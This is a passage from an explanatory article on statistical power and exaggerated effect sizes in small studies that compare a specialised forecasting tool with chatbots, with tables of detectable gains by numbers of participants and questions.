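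An overconfident person is just as hard to identify. Someone whose 80% intervals contain the true score only 60% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of capturing it on at least four of five questions.

Pooling the intervals from eight people gives 40 in each phase. Even if these were independent, a perfectly calibrated group's coverage would usually fall anywhere between about 68% and 92%. They are not, because all eight people forecast the same five scores. If everyone misses one surprising score, coverage drops by 20 percentage points. A study that measures calibration therefore needs many different questions even more than it needs many people.

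### Why significant results from small studies are too large

A small study that finds a significant gain will usually overstate its size. Suppose a tool's true gain is 4 points and the standard error is 8 points. A measured gain is significant only if it is about 16 points or more, which is at least about four times the true gain.

| Study of a tool with a true gain of 4 points | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant results |
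|---|---|---|
| 8 people, 10 questions, different in each phase | 8% | 19 points |
| 8 people, 10 questions, counterbalanced | 32% | 7 points |
| 40 people, 40 questions, counterbalanced | 88% | 4.3 points |

The rows with eight people assume that the tool helps every person equally on every question, while the last row allows gains to vary by 5 points between people and between questions. In the first row, about one in eleven significant results would wrongly suggest that the tool made forecasts worse.

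Gelman and Carlin give a real example with almost the same standard error. A study of voting preferences before the 2012 US election reported a difference of 17 percentage points between women at different stages of their menstrual cycles, with a standard error of 8.1. Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points a generous guess at the true difference, because voters' preferences change so little during a campaign. If the true difference was 2 points, the study had a 6% chance of a significant result. Such a result would have had a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction and would have overstated the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average. The same figures would apply to a forecasting tool with a true gain of 2 points and a standard error of 8.1.

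The exaggeration comes from selection. If researchers published every result, the overestimates and underestimates would average out. But when they publish only the significant results, or readers remember only those, the underestimates are missing from the average.

In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), Gelman recommends these calculations to others but would not typically use them directly, because they depend on statistical significance, which Gelman considers a bad way to summarise data. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since the original article recommends using them both before and after collecting data. The disagreement doesn't affect the arithmetic, and researchers can avoid most of the problem by reporting the measured gain and its plausible range, whether or not the gain is significant.

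### What a small study is good for

Small studies are good at finding common faults before a larger study begins, but they miss many rare ones. If a problem affects one user in four, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight participants will run into it. If it affects one in 20, the chance is 34%.

The study by Mittal and colleagues was useful in this way. Participants complained that the tool was slow, and asked for links to its sources and for broader general knowledge. Reports of limitations in the software fell from five with the chatbots to one with the specialised tool. The two experts who ran short of time also showed that five questions per phase could be too many for one sitting, a problem much better found in a study of eight people than in one of 100.

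A pilot can also test the answer form. Researchers can check whether people understand what "best guess" means, can enter a lopsided interval, and give a percentage when asked for one. They can then fix anything confusing before the main study.

The third use of a pilot is to estimate the standard deviations for the power calculation. These estimates are rough: with eight people, the true standard deviation of the gain between people could plausibly be anywhere from two thirds of the estimate to twice the estimate, even if each person's gain were measured without error. Planning the main study with a value near the top of that range is safer. A pilot should also use many different questions, because a few aren't enough to estimate how much questions vary.

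To decide how large the main study should be, researchers should calculate power for several plausible gains, based on results from other experiments rather than the gain measured in the pilot. Gelman and Carlin warn that early results that look interesting are likely to overstate the gain and lead to a main study that is too small. They also warn against planning for the smallest gain that would be useful, because the true gain may be smaller. For example, a buyer may need a 10-point improvement to justify a tool's price, but that doesn't make such an improvement likely.

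### How the detectable gain changes with size

The table below assumes standard deviations of 12 points between questions, 12 for the remaining variation, and 5 for the tool's gain, both between people and between questions. Each person answers every question, half of them with the tool. The last column also assumes that there are equal numbers of novices and experts, and that any variation in the tool's gain between questions is the same for both groups. With only eight people, the real figures could be up to a fifth higher, because such a small sample gives a poor estimate of the variation.

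At the pace of the novices in the human study, one person would take about six and a half hours to answer 40 questions, 20 with chatbots and 20 with the specialised tool. Researchers can halve this time by giving different questions to different groups. If 40 people work in four groups of ten, and each group has its own 20 questions, the study covers 80 questions. It can detect an overall gain of 3.6 points, the same as when all 40 people answer the same 40 questions. Judd and colleagues recommend this kind of design when each answer takes a lot of effort.

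Adding people helps most with comparing novices and experts. Once a study has a few dozen people, the best way to improve its ability to detect an overall gain from the tool is to add questions. A study with 40 people and 40 questions would be better at detecting an overall gain than one with 1,000 people and ten questions, even though it would collect only 1,600 forecasts instead of 10,000.

| People | Questions in total | Detectable gain, different questions in each phase | Detectable gain, counterbalanced | Detectable difference between novices' and experts' gains, counterbalanced |
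|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 23.5 | 10.0 | 18.0 |
| 8 | 40 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 12.4 |
| 40 | 10 | 22.1 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 40 | 11.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 40 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 21.7 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
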